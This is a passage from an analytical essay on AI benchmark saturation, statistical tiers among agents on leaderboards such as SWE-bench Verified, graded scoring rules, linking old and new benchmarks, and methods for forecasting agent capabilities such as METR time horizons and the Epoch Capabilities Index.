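If the gap is small compared with the noise, R is near 0 and the index S is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, which gives an R of 0.30 and an S of 0.92.

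The usual standard error divides by n, but this formula divides by the square root of n so that the number of tasks has less influence on the result. For 500 tasks, this makes the noise 4.7 times as large. With the usual formula, MATH-500 would have an index of 0.14 and fall in the "low" group.

The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to a benchmark's ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so the calculation leaves out the second condition in their definition. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of language models, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. By the same formula, the Remote Labor Index would have had an index of 0.94 at launch, when the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. A high index is therefore evidence that the top scores are tied, but only the scores themselves show where on the scale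 the tie occurred.

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which appear in AI developers' own reports. They found high or very high saturation in 29 benchmarks, nearly half, including 14 with very high saturation.

They state in their abstract that saturation becomes more common as benchmarks age, but in the revised text they call this trend modest and not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Age was still one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when they analyzed all the properties together.

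The other was the number of tasks, with larger tests less saturated. Part of this result comes from the formula, which includes the number of tasks, n. If a test had 16 times as many tasks and the same scores, R would double, and an index of 0.80 would fall to 0.41. Larger tests do separate models better, but the correlation can't show how much of the effect goes beyond this arithmetic.

Keeping questions private made no visible difference, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks had private test questions, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

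I would not apply the index to hard agent benchmarks without adjusting it, because most have so few tasks. With 100 tasks and scores near 50%, a benchmark would get the "high" label unless the top five agents' scores spanned more than 13 points.

### Ten agents in one tier

In a November 2026 paper, *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Zihan Dong and two colleagues examined ties on agent benchmarks. They sorted agents into statistical tiers by going down each leaderboard and starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The test corrects for the number of comparisons, so the chance of any false split is 5%.

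On 1 September 2026, the top ten agents on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scored between 76% and 80% and formed a single tier, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. Their scores spanned 3.6 points, less than the roughly six-point difference the test can usually detect. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and three tiers. The current number of tiers is uncertain, because the top ten split into two tiers in 59% of resamples of the tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0's top ten also formed one tier, and OSWorld-Verified's formed two.

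Dong and colleagues argue that SWE-bench Verified has not run out of tasks, because the ten agents together solve 91% of them. That figure counts a task as solved if any of the ten agents passes it, which is similar to pass@10, so luck and false passes both raise it.

A score of 91% means passing 455 of the 500 problems, including at least 37 of the 82 that OpenAI's audit found faulty. If agents could pass only the 418 sound problems, the maximum score would be 83.6% and the leaders would already be close to it, so the benchmark may have less room for improvement than the 91% suggests.

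Better grading would help only partly. When Dong and colleagues regraded the top 30 agents with the stricter tests from SWE-ABS, the leading tier shrank from 23 agents to five. But the order of neighboring agents was still mostly noise. The stricter tests reversed eight of the 18 neighboring pairs that had not been tied, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

### Why a higher bar only helps for a while

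The usual response to a saturated benchmark is to make it harder. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimization contests (not to be confused with Agents' Last Exam). The contests give numerical scores, so the researchers could raise or lower the pass mark without rerunning any models.

The pass mark was first set at the median human contestant's result. With that mark, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten models formed one tier, although the benchmark's official contest scores separate those ten into three. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, and the pass mark does not record by how much.

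The researchers then compared several scoring rules on 46 models released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later:

| Scoring rule | Tiers among the earlier top ten | Tiers among the later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human's result | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner's result | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark tuned to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
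| Partial credit up to the median human, none beyond | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded credit that continues past the median human | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A single pass mark can distinguish models only within a limited range of ability. Raising it to the winner's result separates some of the newest models but gives almost all earlier ones a score of zero, which hides the differences between them. Partial credit that stops at the old pass mark doesn't separate the leading models, because they have already passed it.

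The graded rule in the last row gives a valid result this score:

score = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3

J is the quantity that the task measures, such as a speedup or a contest score. J_base is a weak baseline result and J_ref is a human or expert reference, so matching the reference earns a score of 1. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and the expert's version runs four times as fast as the original. An agent that doubles the speed scores 0.5, and one that makes the program eight times as fast scores 1.5. An invalid result scores 0. The maximum of 3 stops a single task from dominating the average.

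Some command-line tasks could use such a rule with little extra work because their tests already compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 18 such tasks out of 89. The test for one database task, for example, times the agent's query, checks that it is fast enough and then discards the time. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks with four models and recorded the quantities. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tied on passes. But on a portfolio-optimization task that all three passed every time, the median speedup was 10.9 times for Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two.

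Graded credit isn't always an improvement. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring already separated the top models well, and graded scoring did so less clearly because a few extreme results added noise. Graded credit also has no obvious use for tasks with one correct end state, such as filing an expense claim. The researchers found no tasks with a measured quantity in their samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench.

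The study has other limits. The comparison of earlier and later models comes mainly from ALE-Bench, and the researchers had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models. When they used only the 32 models whose dates they could verify, graded credit still produced three tiers and the median-human pass mark produced one, but the separation was less clear. Results from AlgoTune, another optimization benchmark, agreed only weakly. The researchers also didn't simulate the new tasks that a real new version of a benchmark adds. The SWE-bench regrading treats the stricter tests as correct, but those tests can be wrong too.

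### How quickly a hard set can fall

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization. The best score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

Epoch AI's posts fill in the steps between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of the next model, which it says is not statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give the next two scores in this table:

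| Model | Set | Score | Private problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, by January 2026 | Original | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Epoch AI updated the benchmark on 12 June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 faults made correct answers fail, no model could have scored more than about 62% on the original set, and the 18 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved would be about 60% of the sound ones. The rise from 38% to 97.6% therefore probably overstates the improvement between those two models.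 Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, says that the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. However, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld, the opposite of what a leak would produce. This is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro's record but is not direct evidence about Astra's.

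Even allowing for the corrections, the set went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in 14 months. But its problems are self-contained mathematics with answers that a program can check, so companies can give a model a lot of automatic feedback on such problems during training. A freelance project with a vague brief and a human client is much harder to practice on, so the rapid progress on Tier 4 may not carry over to such projects.

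### Slower cases

FrontierMath Tier 4 is an extreme example, so it helps to set it beside some of the agent benchmarks discussed earlier:

| Benchmark | Start | End | Months | Gain in log-odds | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (the set changed) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 | 6.6 | 0.47 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 13 | 3.3 | 0.25 |
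| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6%, June 2026 | 31.4% or 44.3%, November 2026 | 5 | 0.6 or 1.1 | 0.11 or 0.22 |

Scores on Tier 4 rose about twice as fast as scores on the Remote Labor Index, although both started near zero. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks may differ in their spread of difficulty, and harnesses and budgets also changed.

Some benchmarks take much longer to saturate. ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, dates from 2019, and ARC Prize verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 only in July 2026. Akhtar and Reuel cite it in their conference slides as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in model design. A trend fitted to the flat years would not have predicted the later rise.

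The 60 benchmarks in the saturation study provide less selective evidence. Of those more than five years old, 45.5% had not reached high saturation. But some may only look unsaturated because many leaderboards do not include the newest models.

Even careful estimates of a plateau can mislead. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs by different models to estimate how many problems any of them could solve. Repeating the same model added little, since 32 runs of GPT-5 solved just one problem that no other run had solved. But ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model had, probably because it alone could search the web. The estimate covered only the models of the time, so a later system with a new tool could exceed it.

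Flaws in the benchmark probably also caused part of the apparent limit. The June update corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

### Why the newest headline is always low

Once a benchmark no longer distinguishes between the leading systems, companies stop quoting it and someone builds a replacement that those systems do badly on. The replacement is useful because scores on it are low. Anyone who follows only the newest benchmark will therefore keep reading that the best AI passes a few percent of the tasks, no matter how much AI has improved.

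Suppose that agents gain one unit of log-odds per period, and that whenever the best score passes 85%, researchers replace the benchmark with a new one on which the same agent scores 5%. The headline scores would be 5%, 13%, 28%, 51%, 74% and 89%, and then 5% again. After three such cycles, agents would have gained 15 units, but the newest headline score would still be 5%.

FrontierMath went from saturation to replacement within weeks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, solved two of the 68 (3%).

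Scores on the new benchmark start low because Adamczewski and Bloom chose problems that no mathematician or AI system had solved, not because Astra had become worse. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives a reasonable motive for the replacement, which is that people were already using Erdős problems informally to track AI systems and a fixed set would add rigor. But the new benchmark's highest attainable score is unknown, because some of its 68 conjectures may stay out of everyone's reach for decades, whereas Tier 4's problems had known answers.

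Replacing benchmarks can also make progress look too fast. Agents mastered most retired benchmarks, so a list of them suggests uniformly rapid progress. A list of benchmarks in current use leaves those tests out, so accurate scores can support either an enthusiast or a sceptic, depending on which list they come from.

Companies' own reports do little to fill the gaps. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, from seven AI companies. Only about a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship, meaning that the benchmark, version, subset and harness all matched. The last flagship card to report SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026. Companies have several reasons to switch benchmarks, including leaked test questions, so these findings don't show that they do it to hide weak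 results.

### Linking an old test to a new one

A trend can continue from an old benchmark to its replacement if the same agents take both tests. Educational testing companies use the same method when they introduce a new version of an exam, and call the shared data an anchor.

Sun and colleagues provide one possible anchor between Terminal-Bench and ALE-CLI, the 105 tasks in Agents' Last Exam that run on Linux and don't require a graphical desktop. Codex with GPT-5.5 scores 82% on Terminal-Bench and 23.3% on ALE-CLI. These scores are 1.5 and −1.2 in log-odds, so ALE-CLI is 2.7 units harder for this agent.

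If the difference in log-odds were the same for every agent, we could convert any score from one test to the other. An agent that scores 92% on Terminal-Bench has log-odds of 2.4. Subtracting the difference of 2.7 gives −0.3, or about 43% on ALE-CLI.

One anchor is too few to trust this conversion, first because of sampling error. If Terminal-Bench had 89 tasks and we treat each score as one run, the 95% interval for the difference is about 2.0 to 3.4 units. The predicted score of 43% could then be anywhere from 28% to 61%.

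The second problem is that the difference may change with ability. A more general conversion is:

log-odds on new test = A + B × log-odds on old test

A single anchor can't determine both A and B, so the calculation above assumed that B is 1. If B were 0.5, because difficulties on ALE-CLI are more spread out, the prediction would be 33%, and if B were 1.5, it would be 55%. Two anchors of different ability are enough to estimate B, and a third gives some check on the result.

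The mix of tasks also matters. The same agent passed 37.2% of ALE-CLI's Near-Term tasks, 19.0% of its Full-Spectrum tasks and none of its Last-Exam tasks. The gap from Terminal-Bench is therefore 2.0 units for Near-Term tasks and 3.0 for Full-Spectrum tasks, and can't be calculated for Last-Exam tasks. An agent that is unusually good at one kind of work would also have a different gap from GPT-5.5's.

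In Sun and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 9.0% and 16.7% on ALE-CLI in five harnesses. Running it on Terminal-Bench in the same harnesses would test the link between the two benchmarks. If they differ by a constant 2.7 log-odds units, the model should score roughly 60% to 75% on Terminal-Bench. Scores far outside that range would mean the link is wrong.

With more anchors, linking can work well. Dong and colleagues divided ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder, newer half, then used three reference agents to connect the two. The result was within one to three points of what they got by using every old model. This was a favorable case, since both halves contain the same kind of contest. (The Epoch Capabilities Index links many different benchmarks through the models that took several of them.)

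The timing of a replacement also affects how well researchers can link it to the old test. Astra's scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and FrontierMath Erdős are 7.2 units apart, but it failed only one problem on the first and solved only two on the second. One more failure on Tier 4 would reduce the gap by 0.7 units, and if Astra had solved the one problem it failed, the gap would be impossible to calculate. Researchers could link the tests much better by releasing the new one while the best agents still fail a good share of the old one, and by running several agents on both.

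## From pass rates to forecasts

A forecaster has to choose a curve, and the choice can matter within months. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Extending a straight line through those two points to November gives about 23%. An S-shaped curve with a maximum of 100% gives about 34%, and continued doubling gives about 40%. The actual score was 41.3%. Doubling came closest this time, although a score with an upper limit can't keep doubling.

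Forecasters can use passes to estimate the length of task an agent can do, or put many benchmarks on one scale, instead of extending a single benchmark's scores. Each method needs assumptions that forecasters can't confirm from the scores alone.

### Fitting a curve to scores by date

The simplest method fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to a benchmark's record scores:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

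Here y is the score at date t, L is the highest attainable score, t₀ is the date when the score reaches half of L, and k is the steepness. This is the logistic model with time in place of ability, so it assumes that ability grows steadily.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared this direct method with a two-step one, which uses a straight line to predict a model's general ability from its release date or training compute, then a sigmoid to convert that ability into a benchmark score. They tried measuring ability by Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and by PC-1, the single number that best summarizes a model's results across several benchmarks.

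They tested the methods on past data. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the best scores in the next one. Then they repeated this with the first two groups and the first three. These are the typical errors in percentage points:

| Measure of ability | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
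| None (direct method) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The extra step helped when the forecast started from the release date. One likely reason is that the sigmoid in the second step can use every model, while the direct method uses only the few that set records.

These tests provide little evidence about how well agent performance can be forecast a year ahead, because they used question-and-answer benchmarks and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

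For their agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo ratings, which are public for most leading models. They ran 17 models in a simple harness and also collected the best public results, which mostly came from harnesses that developers had tuned for the benchmark. In early 2025, they made these forecasts for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best public harness |
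|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The 87% forecast was slightly too high. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best published score was 80.9%. The error of about six points is smaller than the typical error in the back-tests. Assuming no progress would have produced a much larger error, since the best result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models when the forecast was made, was 62.2%.

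Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low because their method ignored models that use more computation for reasoning. The forecasts weren't too low, possibly because they set the maximum score, L, to 100%, when the faulty problems that OpenAI later found may limit scores to about 84%.

The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies to a basic harness with a limit of 50 messages, and companies rarely publish scores from that kind of harness. The predicted dates also depend heavily on the harness. Pimpale and colleagues expected SWE-bench Verified scores to reach 90% around March 2026 with the best harnesses, but not until January 2028 with the basic one.

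Their intervals were wide too. The 95% interval for reaching 90% with the best harnesses ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The 95% interval for matching the expert baseline on RE-Bench, where they had scores for only eight models, ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Why low scores say little about the rest of the curve

A forecaster who has only low scores can't determine both the midpoint and the upper limit of a sigmoid. When y is far below L, the formula is almost the same as:

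y ≈ exp(kt + ln L − kt₀)

The scores determine k and the combination ln L − kt₀, but not L and t₀ separately. Halving L and moving the midpoint t₀ earlier by ln 2 / k leaves the early part of the curve nearly unchanged.

The table shows three curves that all start at 1.0% and reach 7.6% after three periods. Their upper limits are 100%, 60% and 30%.

| Period | Limit 100% | Limit 60% | Limit 30% |
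|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 14.2% | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| 6 | 40% | 33% | 23% |
| 8 | 73% | 50% | 28% |

Up to period 3, the curves differ by at most 0.2 points, which is less than half a project on a benchmark of 240. Sampling error is much larger. With 18 passes out of 240 (7.5%), the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 11%. Even in period 4, the highest and lowest curves are less than four projects apart, but by period 8 the gap is 45 points.

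When someone fits a sigmoid to scores below 10% and forecasts when scores will reach 50%, the date depends mostly on the upper limit they assumed. More scores in the same range help estimate the growth rate, k, but barely help estimate the limit, L.

An audit of the tasks is usually a better source for L, because it can show how many are faulty or impossible. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues took the limit from the benchmark makers' estimates of the best achievable results. Where no such estimate exists, showing the forecast for several limits is probably best.

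### METR's time horizons

METR's method avoids the upper limit by measuring ability in hours of human work. It runs a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%. Each time the task doubles in length, the log-odds of success fall by β. METR's 50% horizons are four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, which implies a β of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

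With a β of 0.6, we can convert a pass rate into a horizon. An agent that passes 2% of 40-hour tasks has a horizon of about 27 minutes, and one that passes 6% has a horizon of about 100 minutes. A rise from 2% to 6% therefore means the horizon has doubled about 1.9 times. If horizons double every four months, that is between seven and eight months of progress.

The conversion works only if the time a task takes humans predicts whether agents can do it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that introduced the method, reports that human time strongly predicted agents' success on METR's software and reasoning tasks.

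METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the blog post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

The estimated doubling time depends on which models mark the start and end. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The doubling time is 6.3 months from GPT-4 to o1 and 3.4 months from o1 to Opus 4.6.

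The last figure is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months if the true value were 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it were 66 hours. Lee therefore argues that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artifact.

The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were too hard for the model. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of 20 hours each and passes seven. With a β of 0.6, its horizon would be about 53 hours. But the 95% interval for seven passes out of ten is 40% to 89%, which corresponds to horizons from about 12 to 230 hours. If it passed all ten, the data would set no upper limit. METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had after the January revision.

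METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

*METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. If the new doubling time is right, the slowdown had not started by November. Still, a steady trend is weak evidence by itself, because if part of the growth came from rapidly increasing one kind of spending, that part may end when companies can't increase the spending as quickly.

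### When longer tasks aren't harder

The Center for AI Safety tested METR's assumption on freelance work using the Remote Labor Index, which records how long each professional took. It grouped the projects by human time and plotted each model's pass rate. The rates were flat or slightly higher for longer projects, which means β in METR's formula is zero or negative. If β is zero, a model's pass rate is the same at every length, so there is no length at which it passes half the time.

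According to the Center, this is because agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a professional but beyond current agents, while agents need only minutes for some digital art and programming tasks that would take a person hours.

Although the pass counts were small, Fable 5's results would probably have shown an effect of project length as strong as a β of 0.6. Suppose the longest quarter of projects took people 16 times as long as the shortest quarter. With that β, a model that passed 30% of the shortest quarter would pass about 4% of the longest. With 60 projects in each quarter, that is 18 passes compared with two. A much weaker effect could have been hard to distinguish from noise.

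METR's finding and the Center's can both be right. Within software engineering, a longer task usually has more steps that can go wrong, but across 23 categories of freelance work, differences between categories can hide this effect. Khanal and colleagues similarly found that task length strongly affected scores on software tasks but hardly affected those on document processing. A forecaster can therefore use time horizons for programming, but has little basis for saying that an agent with a 40-hour horizon can do a 40-hour animation project.

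Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He points out that METR's tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people or agents, and that few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources. He also criticizes METR's use of completion times from a small group of people.

These objections count more against the level of the trend than against its slope. If realistic tasks were always five times harder for agents than METR's tasks, every horizon would be five times too long but the doubling time would be the same. But the slope would be misleading if companies were improving their models mainly on tasks with automatic scoring.

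METR's latest results suggest that this may be happening. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Giving a model automatic feedback is much harder on a task such as choosing a research direction than on code or mathematics.

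### Many benchmarks on one scale

The third approach combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the logistic model to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Each AI model has one capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI estimates them all together, choosing the values that best reproduce the published scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to place easy and hard tests on the same scale.

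The index has risen steadily in recent years. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives Epoch AI's rate as 14 points a year since late 2024. It gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 for a similar index that OpenAI calculates from public and internal tests. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were just behind at 166.

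Points on this scale have no direct meaning, but they can be compared with time horizons. The technology writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, horizons would double every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's estimates but doesn't independently confirm them, because the five-point rule comes from the models that METR measured.

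Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a good test for choosing between trends. It fitted several curves, such as a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures it examined showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. A forecaster who had fitted a straight line before those models appeared would have predicted too little progress, however much earlier data they had.

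A combined index describes each AI model with one number, which depends on the mix of benchmarks included. Suppose a new model gains two units on programming and nothing on office work. If the index included one benchmark of each kind, with equal slopes, the model's estimated capability would rise by about one unit. With three programming benchmarks and one office benchmark, it would rise by about 1.5 units. The second index shows 50% more progress for the same model because three of its tests measure the same skill.

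Overlap also makes the result look more certain than it is. Three programming benchmarks that a model's training affected in the same way provide less information than three unrelated tests, just as repeated runs of one task provide less than runs of different tasks. Public results are also not a random sample of benchmarks, because benchmark makers mostly build tests that a computer can grade, and companies choose which results to announce.

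### How forecasters have done

Experts have sometimes underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems. Their median forecast for 2026 was 14%, but GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 33%.

That score is five of 15 problems, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 58%. A model with a true rate of 14% would solve about two problems on average, and five or more about 5% of the time. The forecast was therefore probably too low, but it isn't clear by how much. If several models took the test and only the best result attracted attention, luck becomes a more plausible explanation.

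Others have expected too much progress. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario from the AI Futures Project had agents completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months. If "months" means at least 320 hours of work, a 40-hour horizon is three doublings short, or almost a year behind at the recent pace. The scenario described rapid progress and was not a median forecast, and the AI Futures Project has since revised its expectations.

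These cases and the 87% forecast for SWE-bench Verified show errors in both directions, but they are too few to establish which method is best. The errors also differ in kind, since the experts underestimated a score on one test, while *AI 2027* described a chain of developments in which AI speeds up its own research.

### Tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have started to publish how often agents succeed at their researchers' real tasks. This evidence avoids some problems of benchmarks, because nobody chose the tasks to be easy to grade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives these estimates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

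| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.3 |

Success on the longer tasks grew 2.7-fold in seven months. But Naam had read an earlier OpenAI chart, covering January to July, as showing a flat 80% horizon. In his November article, he accepts some growth from June to October but calls it far slower than METR's trend implies.

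Both readings can describe the same agents, because a pass rate on long tasks and an 80% horizon measure different parts of the curve. OpenAI's four figures are enough to show how. Suppose that the two groups represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their midpoints on a logarithmic scale), and fit METR's formula through them for each month:

| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
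|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon rose by less than a third, because the curve became flatter. Doubling a task's length reduced the log-odds of success by 0.69 in March but only 0.46 in October. Agents improved more on the long tasks they used to fail than on the short tasks they already did fairly well.

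This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses two groups of tasks and extends the curve from almost three hours down to a quarter of an hour, where OpenAI's actual results may differ. Naam also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, but he raised the figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so the match may be a coincidence.

The two OpenAI reports also cover different periods and count success differently. The September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge results and left out uncertain outcomes. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The November report counts tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. Joining the two charts would mix these changes with real progress.

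The choice of tasks could explain some of the rise. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Success rates differ by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers had switched 40% of all their tasks from this kind of coding to monitoring, the average success rate would have risen by about 22 percentage points even if the agents had not improved.

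A shift that large seems unlikely, and delegation can also shift the other way. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers increasingly gave agents longer and higher-level work. If tasks also became harder within each time group, the true improvement was larger than the figures show.

Naam's strongest point is about the level of performance. He estimates that the horizons implied by the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's 80% horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which he puts at about nine minutes. Some of this gap arises because METR times people with general skill in the field, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. A factor of ten would reduce the gap with OpenAI from 33 to about three, but it wouldn't explain why, according to Naam, the gap is growing.

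Epoch AI's *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks that the organization's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% on the graders' criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two that now lead the ECI, met the standard for employees. As on OSWorld 2.0, models could earn high partial credit without finishing the work.

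### Two readings of a low but rising score

When a score rises from 2.5% to 15.8%, agents still fail at most of the work, but their success rate has grown more than sixfold. People who emphasize one fact or the other tend to draw different conclusions about jobs.

Naam, like Hong and her colleagues, emphasizes how much agents still can't do. On this reading, companies will keep needing people to choose the work, check it and finish it, so agents will mostly change people's jobs rather than eliminate them. Even at the Remote Labor Index's latest record of 41.3%, agents failed 141 of the 240 projects.

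Hinchcliffe warns that the economy is getting better at automating mental work much faster than at creating new work, and he calls on company leaders and governments to act urgently. On this reading, the current failure rate is little reassurance, because by the time agents pass most projects it may be too late to prepare.

The Center for AI Safety says that agents still fall short on most projects, but that the trend "directly captures how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing". The second claim is too strong, because the index measures whether an agent can complete a project that already has a clear brief and input files. It doesn't show whether clients would use the agent, or how much of a freelancer's time goes into finding clients and agreeing on what they want.

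The economic effect of a pass rate also depends on the cost of failure. The 240 projects were worth $600 each on average. Suppose a buyer pays $50 for an agent's attempt and $50 for someone to check it, and hires a professional at the full price if the work isn't good enough. If the agent's chance of passing is p, the average saving per project is:

saving = $600 × p − $100

| Pass rate | Average saving per project |
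|---|---|
| 2.5% | −$85 |
| 5% | −$70 |
| 15.8% | −$5 |
| 41.3% | $148 |

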